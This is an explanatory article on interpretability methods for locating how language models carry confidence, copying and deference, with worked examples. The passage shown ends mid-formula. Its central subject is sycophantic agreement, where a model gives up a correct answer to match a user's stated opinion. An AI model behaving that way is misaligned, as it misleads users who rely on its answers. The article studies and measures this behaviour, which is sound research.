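# Localised or distributed: how language models carry confidence, copying and deference

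## The three behaviours, and what localised and distributed mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that software splits the text into. The model writes a reply by choosing one token, adding it to the text and computing again. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study which computations inside the network produce a given behaviour. Three behaviours directly affect whether a user can rely on a reply: the model can be more or less confident in an answer, it can copy text from its prompt, and it can replace its own answer with the user's. Researchers have not settled whether a few identifiable parts of the network produce each behaviour or a great many parts contribute to it.

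### One prompt, three behaviours

Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day and lists four options: A Mars, B Saturn, C Jupiter, D Neptune. The user adds "I think the answer is B" and asks the model for one letter, then a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is. The correct answer is C, since Jupiter rotates once in a little under ten hours and Saturn takes over half an hour longer.

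When the model is about to give its answer letter, it has a probability for each option. Without the user's remark, these might be 0.70 for C, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for the other two together. Token confidence is how strongly such probabilities favour one next token over the others. Stated confidence is the number the model then writes, such as 85. The model produces that number as further tokens with their own probabilities, so the two kinds of confidence can disagree. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) measured how they relate in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the network's internal state at the line break after the answer explained 38%. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that as a user kept sending messages to Qwen2.5-7B,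 the model's stated confidence fell, while the likelihood of the answer tokens often rose on the same turns.

Copying means raising the probability of a token because it, or something equivalent, occurred earlier in the prompt. Deference means moving an answer towards what the user says or suggests, without new evidence. Suppose the correct answer is C. A model that answers C when nobody states an opinion, but B after the user suggests B, shows sycophantic agreement, which is deference in which the model gives up a correct answer. A model that moves from B to C because the user favours C is also deferring, but its answer becomes correct.

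In the example the user's remark contains the letter B, so a rise in the probability of B could be copying, deference or both. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) partly separated the two with the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which mentions B without saying it is correct. On one standard question set, this bare mention had between half and all of the effect of a sentence in which a professor of the subject says the answer is B. Much apparent deference may therefore be copying, but copying of the literal token cannot explain all of it. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replaced the named option with a description that shared no words with it (hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element"), and eight of the ten internal parts with the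 largest effect stayed the same. The study tested only questions on which the model switched its answer, so the result concerns how switching happens and does not show how often a bare mention would have been enough.

Deference might also depend on low token confidence, and some of that dependence is plain arithmetic. Yao and colleagues define the gap as the lead of the model's own answer over the option the user names, in log-probability, and the push as the amount of that lead which the remark removes:

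gap = log p(own answer) − log p(named option)

push = gap without the remark − gap with the remark

The answer can flip to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. In the example, the gap is log(0.70/0.20), or about 1.25. If the remark changes the probabilities to 0.35 for C and 0.55 for B, the gap becomes −0.45, so the push is 1.7 and the model answers B. A model that starts with 0.97 for C and 0.02 for B has a gap of about 3.9, so the same push leaves C well ahead. Only the first model looks sycophantic, even though the remark shifts both gaps by the same amount.

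Yao and colleagues found roughly this pattern when the remark was in the same message as the question. Within one model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the gap grew several-fold. The protection often failed in conversation, when the same sentence came as a reply to an answer already given. There, the post-trained versions of the open model OLMo 2 changed their answers on every one of their most firmly held items. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an intermediate case. A mildly worded contrary opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was near the boundary between two answers, yet in the most affected models about half of the total effect came from questions they were certain of.

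### The parts of the model

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the small early model GPT-2 small), and passes it through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

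h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

where h(0) is the token's initial vector and h(L) is the stream after layer L. Because everything adds, researchers can ask how much of the final vector came from each part.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the current position with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from those positions to the current stream. At the position where the letter is due, one head might put most of its weight on the B in the user's remark. MLP layers work within a single position and consist of many neurons. Each neuron measures how far the stream points along one direction and adds an amount of another direction that depends on the result (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). Such neurons might supply the fact that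 Jupiter has the short day. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

A direction is a line in the space of these vectors along which some property varies, such as how sure the model is. One direction usually involves all 768 numbers. Nothing in the residual stream makes the individual numbers meaningful units, so a property that looks scattered across them can still be a single direction. This is close to the oldest sense of "distributed" in the field, which Barez and colleagues trace to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others on concepts that a network represents across several units at once.

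A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. A *component* is whatever unit a study counts: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a feature that a separate algorithm has learned to pick out of the activations (the numbers a network computes while it runs). For the planet question, a proposed circuit might consist of a head that fetches the user's B, later heads that select an option, and the path between them.

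### The stages of training

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each head and neuron does, until the network predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

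Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue next-token training on example prompts paired with the responses they want. One version of the open model Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million such pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the people comparing responses tend to favour agreement with their own views, the reward model can learn that preference too, which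 is the usual reason for blaming RLHF for sycophantic agreement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the model before DPO training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct.

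People often use "RLHF" to mean all of post-training, which is misleading for OLMo 2. Its developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage, so researchers often use the model to trace where a behaviour began. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists those stages as SFT, DPO and RLVR, none of which is RLHF in the strict sense. A result from OLMo 2 therefore supports a claim about RLHF only to the extent that DPO resembles RLHF.

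### Four questions inside one word

A behaviour is localised if few units of a given kind carry it, and distributed if many do and none accounts for most of the effect. A claim that a behaviour is localised or distributed has to name the kind of unit, because the two words are used for at least four different counts.

One way to judge whether a behaviour is localised is to count the components that carry it. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by disabling a small set of attention heads, whereas in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B a broader set carried the user's opinion. The count depends on how one defines a component. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weights of attention layers into pieces that each do a recognisable job, and most of those pieces span several heads, so one piece can count as several components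 when heads are the unit. A high count can mean either that many parts hold copies of the same thing or that each holds a fragment that is useless alone. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) points out that disabling one unit at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

Whether a behaviour is localised or distributed can depend on how many layers and token positions it involves. Kumaran and colleagues could raise or lower Gemma's stated confidence by adding a confidence direction at the line break after the answer, most effectively in layers 21 to 25, or at the colon just before the rating, in layers 30 to 35. The same intervention one token after the line break had no effect, even though a simple classifier could decode confidence from the activations at that token and at other positions where intervening had no effect. Stated confidence in Gemma is therefore distributed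 in terms of where the information is present, but fairly local in terms of where it affects the output.

The number of directions is a separate question, because finding one direction that controls a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour has only one. The clearest example comes from another behaviour, refusal. Earlier work had found one direction that turns refusals on and off. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two in Gemma-2-9B, about 75 degrees apart, one for refusals of harmful requests and one for refusals that concern the model itself. Removing either direction mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal. The direction obtained by the earlier method overlapped with both, more with the harmful-request direction (a cosine of 0.68) than with the other (0.24).

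The last count is the number of weights that training changed to produce the behaviour. Measuring it means comparing the model before and after a training stage, whereas the other three counts describe a single model as it runs.

The four answers are independent, as an invented example shows. In this example, two models, P and Q, both have a push of 1.7 from the remark "I think the answer is B".

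| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 100 heads and one neuron | 3 heads |
| Layers and positions | neighbouring layers, one position | layers far apart, three positions |
| Directions | 1 | 40, one for each subject |
| Weights changed by post-training | those of the one neuron | nearly all, each very slightly |

In P, each of the hundred heads adds 0.014 along a single direction that favours B, for a total of 1.4. The neuron detects that direction and adds the remaining 0.3. Disabling any one head removes less than 1% of the push, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time will report a distributed mechanism. Deleting the direction removes the whole push, and a researcher who runs that test instead will report a localised one. In Q, disabling the three heads ends the deference on every subject, while deleting the astronomy direction ends it on the planet question and leaves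 the other thirty-nine subjects unchanged. Three heads can handle all forty subjects because each has an output matrix with many columns, often 64 or 128, and can write as many independent directions as it has columns. Swapping any single row of the table between P and Q would also give a possible network.

The counts matter because they affect what developers can do with a mechanism. If a few parts carry deference, developers can inspect them while the model runs, edit them without much damage elsewhere, and look for them in the checkpoints from each training stage. Chen and colleagues disabled the heads in Llama and left factual accuracy largely intact. All three may be difficult when a mechanism is distributed in every sense, since no single part is informative, removing one changes little, and small changes everywhere look much alike from stage to stage. Most real cases are probably mixed.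 P, for example, is hopeless to edit head by head but easy to edit by direction. Even a well-tested local mechanism offers limited guarantees. Barez and colleagues warn that control over the behaviour does not follow automatically, partly because other parts may compensate for the change, and that an edit that works in one model may fail in another.

Tracing a mechanism to a training stage also requires evidence from before that stage. In P, post-training changed only one neuron, and 1.4 of the push of 1.7 was already there. The claim that RLHF installed deference therefore requires evidence that the parts that now produce it were missing or inactive in the model before RLHF.

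## Tests that tell a local mechanism from a distributed one

Researchers mostly use four experiments to find which parts of a network carry a behaviour. In probing, they read the activations without changing them. In steering, ablation and activation patching, they change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Any one of these experiments can give the same result for a local mechanism and a distributed one, so the useful evidence usually comes from comparing several results.

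### Probing

To probe for deference, a researcher might run a model on a thousand questions that each include a user's wrong suggestion, save the residual stream at one layer and position, and mark the runs in which the model gave up a correct answer. The probe is a formula fitted to those vectors:

estimated chance of deference = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the saved vector, w and b are the fitted numbers, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher reports how often the formula is right on runs not used in the fitting.

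High probe accuracy means that a weighted sum can extract information about deference at that layer and position, but not that the model uses it. Layers add to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes usually stays readable in later layers, even if no head or neuron responds to it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at a layer where removing the relevant directions barely changed the output. A probe may also have learned something that only correlates with deference. Low-confidence answers flip more easily, so a probe that detects low token confidence could predict deference fairly well.

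Low accuracy is also weak evidence, because the information might be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract. For example, it might depend on whether exactly one of two features is present.

### Steering

Steering starts from a direction, often the difference between two averages, and adds a multiple of it to the activations during a new run:

v = average h when the model defers − average h when it does not

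h′ = h + αv

The researcher adds the direction v at different strengths α and records how the behaviour changes. If the model defers on questions where it otherwise wouldn't, adding v is sufficient for deference. This doesn't show that v is necessary, since the model may have other ways to produce the same output. In the study by Jain and colleagues, injecting a few directions reproduced 86% and 98% of the behavioural shift for two kinds of sycophancy, while removing the same directions changed the output by under 7%.

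Steering is also poor evidence of location. Wang and Veitch (2025) found this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* using a method for making answers more truthful. The method fits a probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steers there. At first the choice of heads seemed to matter, because the 16 selected heads raised the truthfulness score far more than random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect.

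Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple directions with optimised ones, trained to make the model favour true answers over false ones while changing only a given set of heads. The random sets now often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as the same training with no restriction on heads. They also tested 24 single heads chosen at random. Five worked as well as the unrestricted training, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

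This makes sense because every head writes to the same residual stream, so a flexible enough edit can insert the required direction at many heads, including ones that have nothing to do with truthfulness in normal use. A plain difference of averages has less freedom to do this, but Wang and Veitch suspect that its apparent precision is partly circular, because the same activation statistics determine both which heads look important and how good the steering direction is at each head.

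### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much of the behaviour goes with it. A researcher can ablate a direction as well as a head, by subtracting the part of the stream that lies along it (for a v of length 1):

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If ablating a component or direction eliminates deference, it was necessary, at least with the rest of the network unchanged. A small drop in deference is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may have done the same job.

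The result can depend on what replaces the component's output. Some researchers use zero, and others use the component's average output over many prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports the objection that both take the network too far from activations it could actually produce. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt and later layers rely on it. Setting that head's output to zero would disrupt those layers, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the head plays a role in deference.

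Activation patching avoids some of this by taking the replacement from another real run. The two prompts should differ in one controlled way, for example "I think the answer is B" and "I think the answer is D". Suppose B leads D by 2 in log-probability in the first run and trails by 2 in the second. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second gives B a lead of 1, the patch has recovered 3 of the 4 units of difference between the runs, or 75%.

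Activation patching copies activations between a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, which does not. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns, while noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why the choice matters with an example in which two parts feed a third. If the third part needs both inputs, noising either one destroys the behaviour, while denoising only one restores nothing. If either input is enough, noising one has no effect, and denoising one restores the behaviour fully. A study that only tests what is lost can therefore miss redundant parts.

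Even a well-measured patching effect may be a poor guide to where a developer should intervene. The best-known evidence comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which studied causal tracing, a form of denoising. In its example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

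Developers of fact-editing methods had used the average result of such tests to choose which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, on 652 facts that the model GPT-J reproduced correctly. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for edits, and close to zero at most other layers. Across layers, layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, which left little variation to predict, but the finding also held for other editing methods, success measures and models. Tracing locates activations that carry the fact in a given run, but an edit can override the fact from a different layer, much as Wang and Veitch later found that random heads could be used to make answers truthful.

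### Faithfulness and completeness

The tests so far apply to single parts. Researchers who propose a whole circuit usually want to know whether it is enough by itself and whether the network can do without it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set an early example for this work in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom left, Tom wrote to" with the name Anna. They judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality (whether it includes only the heads it needs).

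Definitions vary between studies. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, use these, where each term is a score for the behaviour:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

completeness = (clean − circuit cut) / clean

Faithfulness is the share of the effect that the circuit restores on its own, and completeness is the share lost when the researcher removes the circuit from an otherwise intact network. In one case, the clean score was 10.05, and removing the circuit lowered it by 7.92, to 2.13. Completeness was therefore 7.92/10.05, or 78.8%.

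The two formulas have different zero points. If the clean score is 10, the corrupted score is 2 and cutting the circuit lowers the score to 2, the cut has removed the whole difference between the prompts, but completeness is only 80%. A figure of 78.8% is therefore hard to interpret without the corrupted score.

Faithfulness and completeness are most useful together. When faithfulness is high and completeness is low, the circuit can produce the behaviour, but so can the rest of the network, as expected if the circuit contains only one of several copies of the mechanism. Low faithfulness with high completeness suggests that the circuit contains an essential part of the mechanism but lacks other parts it depends on.

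### Two heads and a total effect of 10

Suppose two heads together produce a push of 10 towards the user's answer. They might work in series, with the first head fetching the user's opinion and the second turning it into a preference for an option. They might each add half the push independently. Or they might be redundant, so either one produces the full push when the other is missing. The table shows how much removing them reduces the push.

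| Arrangement | Remove head 1 | Remove head 2 | Sum of single costs | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Additive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Comparing the effect of removing both heads with the sum of their individual effects distinguishes the three arrangements. The joint effect is smaller than the sum for heads in series, equal to it for additive heads and larger for redundant ones. The joint effect alone can't distinguish them because it is 10 in every case. In the overconfidence study, removing the ten highest-ranked parts of one model together had an effect of 8.5, while their individual effects summed to about 20.3, so those parts behave more like components in series than like independent contributors.

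The comparison only works if the score can measure a partial loss. Suppose the model's own answer leads by 4 before the user speaks, and two heads each add a push of 5 toward the user's answer. Removing either head leaves a push of 5, which is still enough to flip the answer, and removing both leaves none. A researcher who counts flipped answers would see no effect from removing either head alone and a complete loss from removing both, and would wrongly conclude that the heads are redundant. Log-probabilities or logits would show the correct drops of 5, 5 and 10.

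With more heads, different arrangements can also cancel out. Suppose four heads have a total effect of 20. Two form a chain that contributes 10, and the other two are copies of each other that together contribute the other 10. Removing each head on its own reduces the effect by 10, 10, 0 and 0. These reductions add up to 20, the same as removing all four at once, so the set looks additive although neither pair is. Testing pairs would reveal the copies, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 234 heads and MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B form 27,261 pairs.

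Removal also can't distinguish two heads that work in parallel and are both needed from two heads that form a chain, because the drops in performance are the same. Denoising can distinguish them, because restoring the first head in a chain lets the second recompute its normal output, while restoring only one of two parallel heads recovers none of the lost performance.

Switching off every candidate head except one is a way to look for redundancy that takes less computation. With two heads this adds nothing, since leaving one on is the same as removing the other, but with more heads it can change the conclusion. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small two-layer model on a copying task and tested the eight heads in its second layer. When they left on one head at a time, the strongest reached about 98% accuracy and several others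 also did well. The seven weaker heads together also reached about 98%. Removing one head at a time would, on its own, suggest that these seven do nothing, because removing any of them had almost no effect, while removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%.

### Concentration curves and controls

When hundreds of components might contribute to a behaviour, the researcher should plot how much of the behaviour is lost as more of them are removed. The researcher ranks the components, then removes the top one, the top two together, and so on. The loss rises steeply and then levels off if the mechanism is local, but rises steadily if it is diffuse. In the invented model P, whose hundred heads each contributed equally to the push, removing ten heads would reduce the push by about a tenth.

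The ranking can make the curve look too flat or too steep. If it comes from removing one component at a time, redundant heads score near zero and end up at the bottom, so the curve stays flat until the last copy is removed. If it comes from noisy estimates, some top components scored high by luck, and a curve measured on the same prompts will look too steep. Measuring the loss on new prompts corrects for this luck.

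Removing any large set of components damages a network, so the researcher also needs to know what a random set would have cost. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, draw a control set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP layers, and define

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

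If a model scores 80% when intact, 70% without the control set and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 30)/80, or 50%. Comparing the circuit only with the intact model would give (80 − 30)/80, or 62.5%.

Even a good random control can't rule out that a circuit for deference might consist of components the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani therefore also removed the circuits of other tasks, using six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in several small open models. With attention heads and MLP layers as the units, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, although most of those circuits had passed the necessity test. A study of deference should therefore also report how its ablation affects unrelated tasks.

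### What counts as one component

The result changed when Li and Subramani counted individual neurons. Removing a task's own circuit now lowered the score by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit, so the circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they were also far less consistent across examples. With heads and MLP layers, a typical example drew 88.6% of its circuit from components that appeared in at least half of the examples for that task. With neurons, the share was 3.9%. Whether the same tasks in the same models look local and general-purpose or scattered and specific therefore depends on the unit counted.

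The size of the units explains much of this. The models contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, one MLP layer holds 8,192 neurons, so a claim that "ten components" carry a behaviour could refer to ten heads or to more than 80,000 neurons. This matters in practice because attribution methods often rank MLP layers highly. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in all six task circuits were MLP layers.

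Using smaller units doesn't settle whether a mechanism is local or distributed either. Li and Subramani built circuits from learned features in one model, and these were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Researchers who report a local mechanism should at least state how many neurons or weights its components contain, and ideally repeat the concentration curve in a smaller unit.

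### Whether the evidence picks out one circuit

All of these tests could succeed for more than one circuit in the same network. Identifiability, a term from statistics, means that the evidence singles out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied it in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations, which are consistent ways to read its neurons as logical steps such as AND and OR.

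When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to do many tasks, has fewer alternative explanations. The researchers accept that toy networks may not be representative, but they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

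Evidence from a language model came a year later, when Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, returned to the name-completion task in GPT-2. They searched for circuits made of edges, the connections from one component to another, and penalised overlap with circuits already found. The search produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the correct name on every test sentence. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. In a set of 20 such circuits, only 11 edges appeared in every one.

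Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that many separate mechanisms support the task and that none is privileged, but their data also allow a more local interpretation. The 11 shared edges alone scored over 90%, and three edges scored 86.7%. Counting overlapping edges gives every edge equal weight, so circuits that share few edges can still share the ones with the largest effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) raises the same possibility about its own measurements, which also weighted all edges equally.

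The two circuits also don't behave like backups for each other. Removing the first leaves more than 90% of the second intact, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, about what it would get by guessing between two names. The search explicitly rewarded circuits whose removal harms performance in this way, so the result isn't independent evidence for a single mechanism, but it does count against simple redundancy.

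Chen, Jin and colleagues found evidence against an essential core. They split the task into its two sentence patterns and found working circuits for each that avoided all three edges. They also removed the edges from the intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This looks like redundancy, although accuracy only measures which name scores higher and could hide a large drop in the margin. The result is also odd because the three edges form one chain, so removing one should do as much harm as removing two.

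The researcher's choices add more variation. When Li and Subramani ranked components for the same task with two standard attribution methods, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one of those methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which the wording of the prompt template also had a systematic effect. The circuits still carry information, because they are more stable than random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices of analysis and measured an instability of 0.27 for the circuits, against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

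Whether it matters that several circuits can pass the same tests depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who only wants to reduce deference can use any circuit that works, which Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable. A claim about training needs more evidence, because even if one of the final model's circuits was missing before RLHF, another may already have been producing deference. The number of components in a discovered circuit is best read as the number that can be enough to produce the behaviour, which may be well below the number the model normally uses.

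### What each hypothesis predicts

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats four results together as strong evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. To tell how the circuit is organised, we need the comparisons in the table below. In the table, "local" means a chain of a few parts, "redundant" means several parts that can each do the whole job, and "diffuse" means many parts that each add a small share. The predictions assume a fixed unit, a score that registers partial losses, and a network that doesn't adjust when a part is missing.

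| Test | Local | Redundant | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can succeed in many places | Can succeed in many places | Can succeed in many places |
| Steer along a direction | Can work | Can work | Can work |
| Ablate or noise one part | Most of the effect goes | Almost nothing changes | A small share goes |
| Denoise one part | Most of the effect returns | Most of the effect returns | A small share returns |
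| Ablate all the parts together | Costs less than the sum of single removals | Costs far more than the sum | Costs about the sum |
| Leave only one part on | Nothing remains | Nearly the whole effect remains | A small share remains |
| Concentration curve of losses | Steep, then flat | Flat, then a jump at the last copy | Steady rise |
| Chosen parts against a matched random set | Chosen parts cost far more | No difference until the set includes every copy | Little difference |
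| Faithfulness of a small circuit | High | High | Low |
| Completeness of a small circuit | High | Low unless it includes every copy | Low |
| Repeat the search for a small circuit | Much the same parts each time | Different parts, each set sufficient | Different parts, no small set sufficient |

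## Why models keep working after a part is removed

Ablation results are harder to interpret when the rest of the network changes in response, as it often does. Disabling a component changes the residual stream that later components read, so their outputs change too, and part of the behaviour survives. Researchers call this self-repair, though much of the effect may have a simpler cause than the network detecting and fixing damage.

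To measure self-repair, a researcher has to separate what a component writes from what the output loses without it. The direct effect of a head is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the answer token. If no later part responded, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the discrepancy:

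self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct name. When they ablated the heads that move this name to the output (the name movers), heads in later layers, which they called backup name movers, began to do the same job. Some other heads that had been lowering the correct name's score now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might lead it to develop spare capacity.

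McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their example runs, one later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

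It's odd that a model can keep working after losing a layer, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate the loss.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete. A model could make up for the loss of the same head almost fully on one token and hardly at all on another, and on some tokens it did better without the head.

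Part of the effect comes from the rescaling step left out of the earlier formula for the residual stream. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes it larger, so removing the head reduces the divisor, and everything that remains counts for more. If the divisor is S before the ablation and S′ after it, then with the other components' outputs held fixed

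change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, removing a head takes away its direct effect of 0.5, and normalisation multiplies what remains by S/S′ = 1.02. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has made up for more than half of the head's effect, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

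Opposing neurons account for another part of the recovery. If a head adds x to a token's logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x instead of x. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The important neurons were rarely the same from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, a small model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

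Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They also took seriously the possibility of genuine backups, where several heads can do the same job, and the earliest does it and writes a signal that it is done. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small support this idea. They also move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, and they start doing so on the name-completion task when given the input of the earlier name movers. Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt, didn't appear to be self-repaired, but Rushing and Nanda offer this only as an anecdotal observation.

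### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, and that the mechanism already operates in the intact model. Earlier studies compared an intact model with an ablated one. Two conditions aren't enough to tell whether a part switches on after damage or its contribution always varies with the strength of an earlier signal, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps.

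They asked four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether a statement was true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and for each model they kept the 478 to 598 pairs in which it judged both statements correctly. They scored each answer by subtracting the average logit of the incorrect answer word, across its various spellings, from the same average for the correct word.

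In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons with a large effect on this margin. They then set the core's activation to chosen values and placed each value on a scale:

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

Here v is the value they set, a is the core's normal activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner statement, and m is the average of a and a′. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4. For the true statement, v = 6 gives λ = +1 and leaves the model intact. Setting v = 4 gives λ = 0, and the neuron's activation no longer distinguishes the two statements. Setting v = 2 gives λ = −1, which fully reverses the signal.

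Ordinary ablation can produce any value on this scale. Setting the same neuron to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size, and λ = +2 on the false one, which doubles the signal without reversing it. An intervention meant to delete the signal therefore pushes both statements towards "false". Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts is safer, but it still produced doses as large as 5.1 on individual pairs in Ahmad and colleagues' data.

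At each dose they measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the correct answer. They call these parts directions. Most are single neurons, and the others are slices of an attention head or MLP layer, each with a fixed output vector. To measure one, they replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement, where they had applied the matching dose to the core, and recorded how far the margin fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the results came close to a straight line:

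E(λ) = own + γλ

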